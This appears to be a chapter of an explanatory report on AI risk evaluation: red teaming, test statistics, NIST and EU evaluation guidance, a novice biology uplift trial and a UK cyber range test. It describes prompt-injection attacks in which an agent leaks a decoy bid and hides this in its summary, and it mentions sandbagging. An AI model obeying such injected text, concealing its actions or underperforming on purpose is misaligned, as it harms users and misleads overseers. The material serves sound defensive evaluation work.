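One partial remedy is to start with the harm and work backward, which engineers call fault tree analysis. The firm would try to list every way a confidential file could leave, and would probably think of someone attaching the wrong file as well as the hostile email. Checklists also help, such as the 24 categories in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which come from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. But a checklist compiled from published risks will miss those that nobody has described.

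The Code therefore requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior without a fixed scenario. At the firm, a few employees could spend a week using the agent on decoy files for any task they liked and report anything odd. They might discover that it copies confidential figures into calendar invitations, a route nobody had thought to put in the table. However, their time is limited, and they may overlook the same things the designers did.

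The European Commission's chapter calls for monitoring after release and suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and regular conversations with people the model affects. To find serious incidents, developers must also review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell outsiders about any direct channels for reporting. These sources can reveal a harm even if no one has described its cause in advance. The firm can get some of the same benefit from an alarm that goes off when restricted material leaves by any route, whatever the agent was doing at the time.

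Reporting channels work only if someone recognizes the harm and has a reason to report it. A supplier who receives the bid by mistake may delete it, and a competitor who stole it will probably keep quiet.

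## Red teaming: searching for ways a system can fail

Suppose the engineering firm from the previous section has tried its office agent with 20 employees. It must now decide whether to give the agent to all 400 and let it send mail outside the firm. It hires a red team for two weeks to find out whether an outsider could use the agent to get a confidential bid. The example is invented, but the exercise follows the steps that published guidance recommends.

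### Before the first attack

The firm first writes down how it will respond to each possible result. If an outsider can obtain a decoy bid, the firm will keep outside mail off. If only someone with a manager's stolen account can do it, the firm will allow outside mail but require approval for attachments. The AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends naming the decision and the person responsible for it, because otherwise a red team can write a compelling report that nobody has a duty to act on.

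Next, the firm specifies the system under test: the model version, its instructions, the mail filter, the tools, the permissions and any memory of earlier sessions. A failure that occurs only with the filter off may not matter for staff who will always have it on. If the supplier updates the model a week later, a clean result doesn't cover the new version. If the supplier won't describe a component, the red team lists it as unknown rather than guessing.

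The attacker in the threat model is the outside competitor from the previous section, who may have several months. The red team has only two weeks, so the firm shows it the agent's instructions to save time. The red team must then state in each finding whether the attack depended on knowing the instructions, since a real competitor might not have them.

The rules let the team attack ten test mailboxes and a folder of decoy files, but not clients' accounts or suppliers' systems. The AI Research Center models such rules on a 2008 NIST guide to security testing, which covers authorized access, data handling, emergency contacts and the signatures of those accountable. The team must stop if a real file leaves the firm or if the agent reaches a system outside the test, and a named manager can stop the exercise at any time. The firm should also decide beforehand whether testers may keep exploring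 a severe failure once they have confirmed it, because further attempts may reveal how far the problem extends but may also cause damage.

Detailed rules could make testers predictable, especially if the firm dictates their prompts. The usual solution is to specify the target, the limits and the evidence required, and let the testers choose their attacks.

### The search, the finding and the repair

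The team begins with a wide variety of messages. Most do nothing, but a few produce a partial failure, such as the agent opening a file it didn't need, and the testers develop these further. Time pressure can distort this process. In one exercise reviewed in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024), testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and did not explore others. The firm can reduce this problem by reserving days for the harder steps in its threat model, even if early results are disappointing.

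On the fourth day, a message that looks like a supplier's query makes the agent attach part of the decoy bid to its reply. A screenshot of that reply would be weak evidence, because it could leave out earlier messages, the settings or a dozen failed tries. A usable finding contains enough for someone else to check it:

| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Agent version 3.2, mail filter on, outside mail on, no stored memory; May 14 |
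| Access the attacker needs | An ordinary outside email account; no knowledge of the agent's instructions |
| Expected behavior | The agent answers the query and sends no restricted file |
| Observed behavior | The agent attached three pages of the decoy bid and left this out of its summary to the employee |
| Full history | Every message, tool call and reply, in a folder that five people can open |
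| Reproduction | 8 successes in 20 fresh sessions; a second tester had 7 in 20 |
| How the team judged success | The mail log shows that the file left |
| Severity and reasons | High: any outsider could try it, the loss is permanent and the employee sees no sign of it |
| Known limits | English only; not tried from a manager's account |
| Owner and next step | The head of IT repairs it; retest before the firm turns on outside mail |

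Repeating a successful attack matters because an AI system's responses vary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition whose organizers later reran a selection of successful attacks. Many failed the second time, even against the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half still worked. An attack that succeeds in 8 out of 20 sessions is a confirmed system failure, and an attacker can try again. If the team can't repeat a success at all, it should keep the record but mark the finding as unconfirmed.

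A severity rating should depend on the harm, who could cause it and how visible it would be, not on how clever the attack was. An employee who notices a wrong attachment can call the recipient within minutes, whereas a hidden leak may continue for months. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and gave a final response that concealed it. The firm can have two people rate each finding separately, using criteria they wrote before the search began, and discuss any difference.

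Repairs can be too narrow. If the firm blocks only the exact wording of the message, the competitor can reword it. Requiring approval before any restricted file leaves would stop many attacks that the red team never tried. Training the model on the red team's attacks is another option, but *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more such attacks left agents easier to hijack.

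The retest should therefore include the original attack, new variants and a set of ordinary tasks, because a repair that blocks every attachment would make the agent much less useful. It also needs enough repetitions to catch an attack that still works occasionally. If the repair only cut the attack's success rate from 40 percent to 5 percent, there would be a 36 percent chance that the attack failed in all 20 reruns, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. With 100 reruns, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 0.6 percent. Majumdar and colleagues also want organizations to verify that a fix doesn't introduce new problems, and call red teaming without tracked and verified repairs "performative".

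### How instructions change the findings

Two red teams with the same target and amount of time may find different things because their instructions differ. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Their instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words with rules, examples and definitions of harm.

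The researchers then tested how much this matters. They rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five models, for 22,500 in all. Another AI model scored the responses, 20,812 of which were usable.

Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1 percent) than when they didn't (18.7 percent). Success rates were 18.0 percent for short instructions, 14.9 percent for medium ones and 19.2 percent for long ones.

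The effect of naming a specific harm depended on the subject. Against GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models, instructions that mentioned only physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time, but those that mentioned loss of life succeeded only 5.1 percent of the time, probably because the more explicit attacks triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often across the five models. Overall, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

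The evidence is stronger for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately, than for the effects of examples and definitions. Those came with the original instructions, so other features of the instructions may explain part of the difference. The success rates also combine harms of different severity, so instructions with a higher rate may have produced milder failures. All the attackers were AI models, and people may respond to instructions differently. Even so, if a red team finds few problems of some kind, its instructions are one possible reason. Readers need to see the instructions, or at least a description of them, before treating the result as a fact about the model.

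### Experts, the public and automated attackers

Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey of early red teaming covers six exercises, on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude, and 104 research papers. Experts could work in an open-ended way, and two of the cases involved six or seven months of red teaming before release. Experts had time to look for complicated harms, but whoever chose them also influenced which harms they looked for. Crowds of paid workers or conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. The organizers published specific examples of the harmful behavior in only half of the cases.

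Expert red teamers are of limited use if their employer doesn't want to hear what they find. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They usually tested a product after developers had built it, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One red teamer recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of a test that the defenders should win. In one government project, six junior testers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers. Another interviewee thought in-house testers became predictable because they knew how their colleagues had trained the model and looked for flaws in the same places.

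Some interviewees came through personal referrals, and more than half had under a year of experience, so the study can't show how common these pressures are. It does show how a competent team can produce a weak search. For example, a final report may contain few findings because managers told testers to stop an attack that was working.

Public exercises bring in people with no stake in the launch. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three from late 2024:

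- **A national exercise with NIST.** Any adult living in the United States could join the online qualifying round, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers.
- **An in-person exercise at a security conference.** The organizers chose red teamers from the 30 best performers in the national exercise. Over three days, two teams attacked office software from four owners, using six categories of risk from a NIST framework.
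- **A Singapore government challenge.** Participants looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

The Singapore exercise shows the clearest advantage of wide participation, since a team of English-speaking engineers would probably miss an insult that depends on local history. But the paper mostly describes how the exercises worked and gives no success rates, so it can't establish that the public finds more than experts would. A film guide that reveals an ending is also weak evidence of how well a model would protect dangerous information, which an attacker might work much harder to get.

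According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, even experienced researchers who find a flaw outside an organized exercise struggle to work out where to report it. Recipients don't share reports with other affected groups by default, so the finder has to contact each one.

Automated attackers are cheap to run, can run continuously, and are useful for trying many variations on a weakness that a person has found. Most of the people Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or a poor fit for the work. These complaints may already be out of date for technical attacks. In December 2026, Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that two models had completed a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research.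 But people still need to check findings about whether a reply would hurt a vulnerable teenager, because a model that can break into a network isn't necessarily a good judge of that.

### Testing the model or the system

A red team may attack a model alone or the whole system around it. Tests of the model alone are easier to repeat and can reveal a weakness that affects every product built on it. In the firm's case, such a test might show that the model obeys hidden instructions in 2 percent of attack messages. It wouldn't show whether the mail filter stops those messages or whether the agent has permission to open the bid.

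Testing the system answers those questions and can also reveal failures in the connections between parts. For example, the filter might check the text of an email but not its attachments, which the agent also reads. Testing the model alone would not find that. However, a system that passes may be relying on a single safeguard. CSET suggests running the same exercise on versions with and without the safeguards. If the agent never leaks with the filter on but leaks easily with it off, the firm knows how much it relies on the filter, and someone should review the decision before the filter is switched off.

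The large public competitions have moved toward testing whole systems. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, run by the security company Gray Swan, used realistic but simulated settings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a later three-week Gray Swan bug bounty that targets agent software already in commercial use.

### What a successful attack proves

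If a firm claims that an outsider can't make its agent send a restricted file, one reproducible success refutes the claim, even if the attack took 10,000 tries and used a message nobody would normally write. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof".

The share of attacks that succeed is much harder to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues report a competition with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. It tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Every attack was an indirect prompt injection, placed in a single piece of outside material such as an email or a web page. After removing duplicates, the organizers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from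 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every message in the competition was an attempt to cause harm, whereas nearly all ordinary emails contain no attack, so these rates don't mean that Claude Opus 4.5 would cause harm in one ordinary session out of 200. Unlike most real attackers, participants could also read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn rather than as real-world attack frequencies. That bound applies only to attacks like those the participants tried.

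The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Attacks succeeded in 3.2 percent of all attempts and 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. A headline could use either rate, although both count the same successes against the same models.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a more serious example in a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack method and 31 percent for a rival. The study generated 392 responses to each harmful request with its own method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one response with the rival method. To see how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests from another study to an older Llama model 50 times each, without any special attack. For 83 percent of the requests, at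 least one response counted as a success. Many of those requests were also not very harmful. In a category meant to test banned political activities, only one of the ten requests clearly broke the relevant company's policy.

Scoring errors can also make equally safe systems look different. In an example from the same paper, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50 percent, and an automated judge scores 80 percent of responses correctly for each. The judge tends to miss successful attacks on one system and to count failed attacks on the other as successes, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor should check the judge's errors on each model separately before concluding that safety has improved.

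### Repeated attempts

A low success rate may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

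If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 1 percent average arises because one attack in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. A tester who picks one attack at random and sends it 500 times still has only a 1 percent chance of success. Many attempts may therefore test very few ideas. Zorz warns that a large collection of successes may likewise be one attack repeated. The firm should count distinct kinds of attack as well as messages.

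Attackers also learn, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late, when participants had already had weeks of practice, and caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Defenders can reduce an attacker's chances. If the firm blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, the remaining 490 never reach the agent unless the attacker switches accounts.

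An average can also hide large differences between targets. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If every attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, the formula would predict at least one success in about 80 percent of the scenarios, or about 30. Participants actually succeeded in 13. Either they concentrated on some scenarios, or some were much harder. For a release decision, the list of the 13 scenarios is more useful than the average, because a developer can see which tasks are unsafe and restrict those first.

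### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the firm's red team sends 500 varied messages and none of them works. If each had a 1 percent chance of success, this would happen only about 0.7 percent of the time, so the firm can reasonably conclude that such messages succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But if the true chance were 0.1 percent, the team would still find nothing 61 percent of the time, and a competitor who sent 5,000 similar messages would almost certainly succeed at least once.

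This calculation assumes that the competitor is no better than the red team. In the competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. For four of the five, a single participant supplied every successful example. The most successful template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, but even with hundreds of entrants, the contest could have missed it if one person had not taken part.

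Attacks that beat a weak model may also fail against a stronger one. Of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. A red team's success against last year's chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it could break a stronger model. If it fails to break the stronger model, the team's own limits may be the reason.

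More time might also have helped. For every model in the competition, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in step with the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. A red team that is still finding new failures on its last day has probably stopped too soon.

A report of an unsuccessful search should state who took part, how long they worked, what access they had and which kinds of attack they tried. It also helps to test a version without safeguards, as CSET suggests. If the team can't make the agent leak a decoy file even with the safeguards off, the team's failure to do so with them on is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

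The result also goes out of date as models and attackers change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists five further rounds of the Gray Swan competition between the start of 2026 and August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for a new version in October. The firm can set a date for the next search for failures in its own agent, and bring it forward if the supplier changes the model or someone publishes a new kind of attack.

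### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer. All six exercises in their survey uncovered risky or harmful behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Public accounts of the repairs were often so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether developers had fixed the problems. Interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest why an employer might prefer red teaming that neither stops a release nor lets outsiders check the repairs. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company put shareholders first and aimed only to avoid being the least compliant on AI safety.

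The lack of blocked releases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because six publicly reported cases are not a representative sample and a developer that repairs a serious flaw may have no reason to cancel the launch. Feffer and colleagues also found that red teaming in every case revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to vague exercises that companies offer as general proof of safety, but they don't recommend that companies stop looking for failures.

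The AI Research Center replies that an exercise can produce useful results if it has a defined scope, retained evidence and a retest. The 2024 survey proposes a similar remedy, asking that reports state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the same system. With those details, a regulator could give less weight to an exercise in which, for example, four interns spent a week testing a product for millions of people.

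A company can keep good records and still choose an easy target, though. The firm could leave stolen manager accounts out of the scope, document everything else perfectly and pass. It could also find a serious flaw, record it properly and launch anyway. Outside evaluators may help with the first problem if they have a say in the scope. The firm's written commitment helps with the second. Before the search, the firm committed to keeping outside mail off if an outsider could obtain the decoy bid, and the red team has now shown that an outsider can. If the firm turns on outside mail before the repair passes its retest, it will break its own rule, and the record will show who made the decision.

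## TEVV: measuring a system against stated requirements

The red team in the previous section showed that an outsider could make the engineering firm's office agent attach part of a confidential bid to a reply. The firm has since changed its mail system to hold any outgoing message with restricted material until an employee approves it. Before giving the agent to all 400 employees, the firm wants to know how reliably this hold works in ordinary use. To find out, it has to measure the hold against criteria it has fixed in advance. The firm's figures are again invented.

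### From an objective to a score

The firm wants confidential files to leave only when an employee has decided to send them. Nobody can measure that directly, so the firm chooses a property that a tester can observe: the share of outgoing messages containing restricted material that the system sends without holding them.

What counts as a failure depends on how "restricted material" is defined. If it means a whole attached file, an agent that pastes three pages of the bid into an email passes the test. The firm therefore counts any attachment from a restricted folder and any copied passage of more than 30 words. This definition still does not cover paraphrases, and the firm records that gap. NIST gives a larger example of the same problem in its 2025 outline, noting that an organization that treats system security as only the security of the model will get results that ignore the infrastructure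 around it.

The specification requires the system to hold "every" such message, but no finite sample can prove that it does. Before testing, the firm decides to accept 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 message in 100 gets through.

For the sample, the firm randomly picks 300 emails from last year in which employees sent restricted material to clients and suppliers. It turns each one into a task for the agent, replacing the files with decoys. If the IT department chose the tasks by hand, it might pick cases it had designed the hold to catch.

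The procedure fixes the agent's version and settings and starts a fresh session for each task. A script reads the mail log and marks each message as held or sent. It must also confirm that the agent tried to send something, because a crashed session would otherwise look like a success. Two employees check 50 of the script's decisions by hand. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends comparing automated scoring with human judgment.

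The system holds all 300 messages. That score alone would be of little use to the managers who must decide. NIST wants readers to learn what the evaluators could and could not measure, how accurate and general the results are, and how they may change over time. The firm's report should name the agent version, explain that the sample came from last year's mail and contained no attacks, and mention the paraphrases. It should also specify what would require a repeat test, such as a model update.

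### Passing verification and failing validation

The 300 tasks verify, within the limits of the sample, that the hold meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the hold does what the firm wanted, which was to make sure a person decides. When the firm wrote its threat model, it did not test its assumption that employees read a request before approving it.

To test this, the firm has 20 employees use the agent for three weeks and adds 40 wrong attachments, all decoys, to their approval requests. The employees approve 26 of them. Each employee receives about 60 requests a day and typically spends two seconds on each. The system holds every message, as specified, but most of the wrong files would still have left the firm.

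The fault lies in the specification, so more verification would not have found it. The firm could ask for approval only when a recipient has no connection to the project, and show the recipient's name beside the first page of the file. It would then have to repeat both assessments, because the new rule might miss messages that the old one caught.

A product can also fail verification but pass validation. For example, an agent that takes five seconds to reply when the specification allows three has missed a requirement, but its users may not care.

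Validation costs more because it needs people doing realistic work. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, which is an attempt to share that cost. The forum asks large remote panels to use commercial AI systems on set tasks and to describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned them. Sponsors can learn about conditions similar to their own without exposing private data. A panel might well have revealed the two-second approvals. But panelists don't have a client waiting for a reply, so they may be more patient than the firm's staff.

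### What 300 clean trials show

The formula for repeated attacks also works for clean trials. If the system lets through an unknown share p of restricted messages, n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could plausibly be, set that probability at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

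p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1 percent. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The firm has just met its criterion, but it has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If 400 employees send a total of 50 restricted messages a day, a 1 percent rate means an average of one failure every two days.

| Independent trials | 95% upper limit with no failures | 95% upper limit with one failure |
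|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A limit ten times lower needs ten times as many trials. To show that a serious harm happens less than once in a million uses, developers would need about 3 million trials in which it never occurs. This is one reason they also rely on other kinds of evidence.

The trials must be independent, and repeating one task can add as little information as repeating one attack. If the firm had run 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing on the same task, the limit would be near 10 percent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) deals with a less extreme version of this problem. It separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark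 is meant to represent. Repeating the same questions gives a better estimate of accuracy on the benchmark but cannot remove the uncertainty about accuracy on the wider range. The paper's statistical models account for differences between questions as well as variation between repeated answers, and it illustrates the method with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

The trials must also be representative of the messages the system will receive in use, and they won't be if an attacker chooses those messages. Suppose the hold always fails on one kind of message, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of those that employees send. A random sample of 300 messages would miss that kind about 97 percent of the time, and the firm would correctly report a low average failure rate. An attacker who discovered the flaw could send only that kind of message and succeed every time.

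A change in use can have the same effect without any attacker. Perhaps the unusual messages come from one client's document-sharing software, and the firm wins a large contract with that client. Those messages soon make up a fifth of the firm's restricted mail, so the hold fails 20 percent of the time, although nobody has altered the system. The firm can guard against this by tracking what kinds of mail the agent handles and repeating the test when the mix changes.

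### Two drafts from NIST

The TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST released as a draft in August 2026, helps an organization decide what to measure and how. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. The firm's work fits them like this:

- **Articulate and organize.** The firm states that an employee must decide whenever a confidential file leaves.
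- **Define and construct.** It defines restricted material, chooses the tasks and plans the staff trial.
- **Apply and measure.** It runs the 300 tasks and the three-week trial.
- **Synthesize and interrogate.** It compares the two results and finds that the hold works but the approvals don't.

The second stage produces the "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. In the firm's case, the task test and the staff trial could be Events, and the script that reads the mail log could be a Tool. "Messages held" and "requests read" could be Blocks related to employees' control over confidential files.

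The framework has no standard list of tests that every AI system must pass. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, welcomes this because organizations can become good at proving they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk. But a company that sets its own objectives can choose easy ones, so an outsider should read the objectives before the scores. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

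NIST AI 800-2 is narrower. It covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents, in which software gives the model tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST wrote these voluntary practices mainly for technical staff. AI 800-2 would cover the firm's 300 tasks but not the trial with employees.

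NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drew on research into the reliability of AI agents. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the draft. The network's own guidance complements the draft with advice for outside evaluators but does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it and still not know whether a score of 80 percent is a reason to delay a release.

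### What the EU Code requires of an evaluation

For models with systemic risk, Appendix 3 of the European Commission's safety and security chapter goes further by requiring evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the test itself, which it would not have been if the firm had counted crashed sessions as successes. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means another team could follow the same procedure and get a consistent result.

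The appendix also requires elicitation, which is work to bring out a model's full abilities. A low score is poor evidence of inability if the tester wrote one clumsy prompt and gave the model no tools. Testers can give the model more computing time, better software, or additional training. They must match the skill of likely misusers and at least match the tools and software the model is likely to have in real products. Elicitation should also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

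Meeting these requirements takes time and access to the model. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Testers should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability. They should also have enough engineering support to find software faults that lower the score. Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or an early search finds nobody suitable. If the search finds nobody, developers must account for the added uncertainty. They may not store or analyze the outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

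Elicitation can also make a score too high. A tester who tries 200 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result may have found a prompt that suits only those questions. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record every change and its effect on the results, and to apply the same scoring to every model. It allows different prompts if the purpose is to find out the best each model can do.

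Safeguards need their own tests. The more heavily a decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thorough the tests the Code requires, including tests under deliberate attack. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the set of jailbreaks is fixed, this comparison measures improvement on known attacks. An attacker would also face OpenAI's other safeguards, such as closer monitoring of high-risk accounts.

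### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They turned off the models' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests. The five tasks stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants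 received goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group each person was in.

The researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The difference was not significant, but this does not show that AI had no effect, because with only nine people finishing, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on this measure.

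Several other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The gap was wider among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7 to 62.5 percent), but that comparison is less reliable because people decided whether to keep attending after the random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

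A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 tracked. To make better use of the sparse data, Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The chat records may explain why strong test scores didn't lead to more finished work. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA design task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

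The trial is evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not enable many novices to complete this work in eight weeks. A very large gain on a typical task is also unlikely. The trial can't show whether people with laboratory training would benefit more or less than novices did. A determined group might spend longer than four hours learning to use the models. By December 2026, the models in the trial were well over a year old, so a developer could reuse the trial's design to test a new model but should not rely on the old result.

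On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced further draft guidance on such studies, with comments open until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general.

### Two models in a simulated company network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI models can practice attacks without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute has built. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

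The models had no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the computing infrastructure stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and that its computing cost was about $50.

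Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack through the public service. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Turning off safeguards was a sound choice for measuring ability, since a refusal would not have shown whether the model could do the work. With them off, the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, and it applies more directly to someone who steals the model or gets past its safeguards.

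The lack of defenders leaves a larger gap, because the test does not measure how likely a security team would be to notice an intruder within the five hours. Researchers could correct the setup error and run the test again. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between models is still informative, because the older model failed despite it.

The earlier calculation also applies to failures. GPT-6.2 Astra had none in 12 runs, so the exact 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 22 percent, and its success rate on this range is probably at least 78 percent. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 25 percent.) But all 12 runs used the same network. They show that success on Zero Energy was not luck, and give much weaker evidence about how many other networks the model could defeat.

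The test therefore supports the claim that both models can compromise a hardened network without human help under these conditions. It also shows rapid progress, because no model had completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Nobody can use the result to calculate how often criminals with the public version of Astra would break into real companies.

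Defenders can act before they have that number. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

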